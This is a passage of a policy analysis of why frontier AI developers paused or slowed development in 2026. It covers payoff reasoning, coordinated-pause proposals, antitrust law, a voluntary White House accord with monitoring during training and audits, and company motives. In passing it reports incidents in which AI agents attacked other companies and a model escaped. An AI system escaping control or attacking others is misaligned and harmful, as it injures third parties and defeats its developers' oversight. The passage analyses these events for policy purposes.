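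A developer with a large lead, by contrast, could earn more by pausing even if its rival continued. If pausing alone would cost it only $50 million of business, it would earn $350 million by pausing and $300 million by continuing. This matches Anthropic's February policy, under which the company might pause when it is well ahead but not when a competitor is close.

OpenAI paused in August and September without waiting for its rivals. Both pauses followed incidents, which probably raised the losses that OpenAI expected from continuing, so they do not necessarily contradict the table. If a developer's expected losses from its own accidents rise from $150 million to $300 million, it earns $150 million by continuing against a continuing rival and $200 million by pausing, so it pauses whatever its rival does. Short pauses also give a rival little time to win customers. The pauses of 2026 are therefore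 weak evidence that a developer would stop for many months while a close competitor continued.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of the frontier companies, describes the same intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown of the whole frontier.

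### Making a joint pause believable

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match that commitment.

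The evaluators would help each developer judge whether its rivals were keeping their promises, though they would not make anyone pause. This help matters when a developer has to be two-thirds sure of a rival before pausing. Olson and Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic had pointed out in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Evaluators inside a company are better placed than outsiders to notice a hidden training run. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

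Competition law complicates the second step. American antitrust law targets agreements between rivals, so a company that decides alone to pause runs little risk, according to Lawfare. The risk grows as companies commit to pausing together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett examine this problem in *Coordinated Pausing*. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause similar models until the danger is under control. They describe four versions, from voluntary pausing to a legal duty to test and pause. A legal duty looks strongest in the two-developer example, because it doesn't depend on an agreement between competitors and can penalise a developer that continues.

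An American law would not bind Chinese developers, though. For an American company worried mainly about China, a pause across the US industry resembles pausing alone. Amodei gives this as one reason he considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, although he still wants the industry to slow down. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. If thezvi is right, a moderate delay would do American companies relatively little harm.

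On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies agreed to monitor models during training as well as after release. The accord therefore covers some internal risks that a release rule would miss. Each company also agreed to have an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee that reviews the audits.

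The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although President Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Without a penalty, the accord leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. It could still make a joint pause easier if the audits gave each company reliable information about the others, but the board committees are inside the companies and rivals don't see the reports, so they learn little from them. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met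 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out his principles for a federal law, including the wait before internal use, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hours later, OpenAI proposed that every developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

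OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If other developers did the same, each could see roughly how fast its rivals were advancing. But the figures would be self-reported, so a company could cheat by leaving out its best model.

### Why the companies held back

Concern for safety explains much about the pauses. OpenAI's September tests found weaknesses, and the company fixed them before resuming. Many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But a developer interested only in profit would also want to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so the repairs don't show whether OpenAI acted out of concern for safety or for profit.

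Reputation gives such a developer another reason to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that focusing more on safety would have a downside, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. If scarce researchers prefer a cautious employer, a pause can help a developer recruit them, which offsets part of what it loses by pausing.

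Legal exposure probably mattered too, since a company that changes nothing after one escape will find it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. State law may also have required part of the August slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. If the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53 contains the same commitment, ignoring it would have violated the law, though the small fine would have mattered less than the threat of lawsuits and lost customers.

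Some companies file a legal compliance document separate from their own safety policy. thezvi notes, for example, that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the company's own policy may not be enforceable under SB 53.

Companies may also have held back to prevent regulation or to shape it. Prevention is a more plausible motive for the voluntary accord than for November, when Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block his own company's training runs. A wish to shape regulation is harder to rule out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb its fixed costs more easily than start-ups can (Ya Libnan). Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the objection, but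 a start-up that reached the frontier would still be less able to afford the costs than its established rivals.

Self-interest is enough to explain OpenAI's August and September pauses, because both were short and followed incidents. It explains Anthropic's November delay less well, since Amodei says no incident caused it and it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic announced the delay in a public essay calling for legislation, and it describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Its decision in January will be more informative, because extending the delay while a close rival releases a better model would be much harder to explain as public relations.
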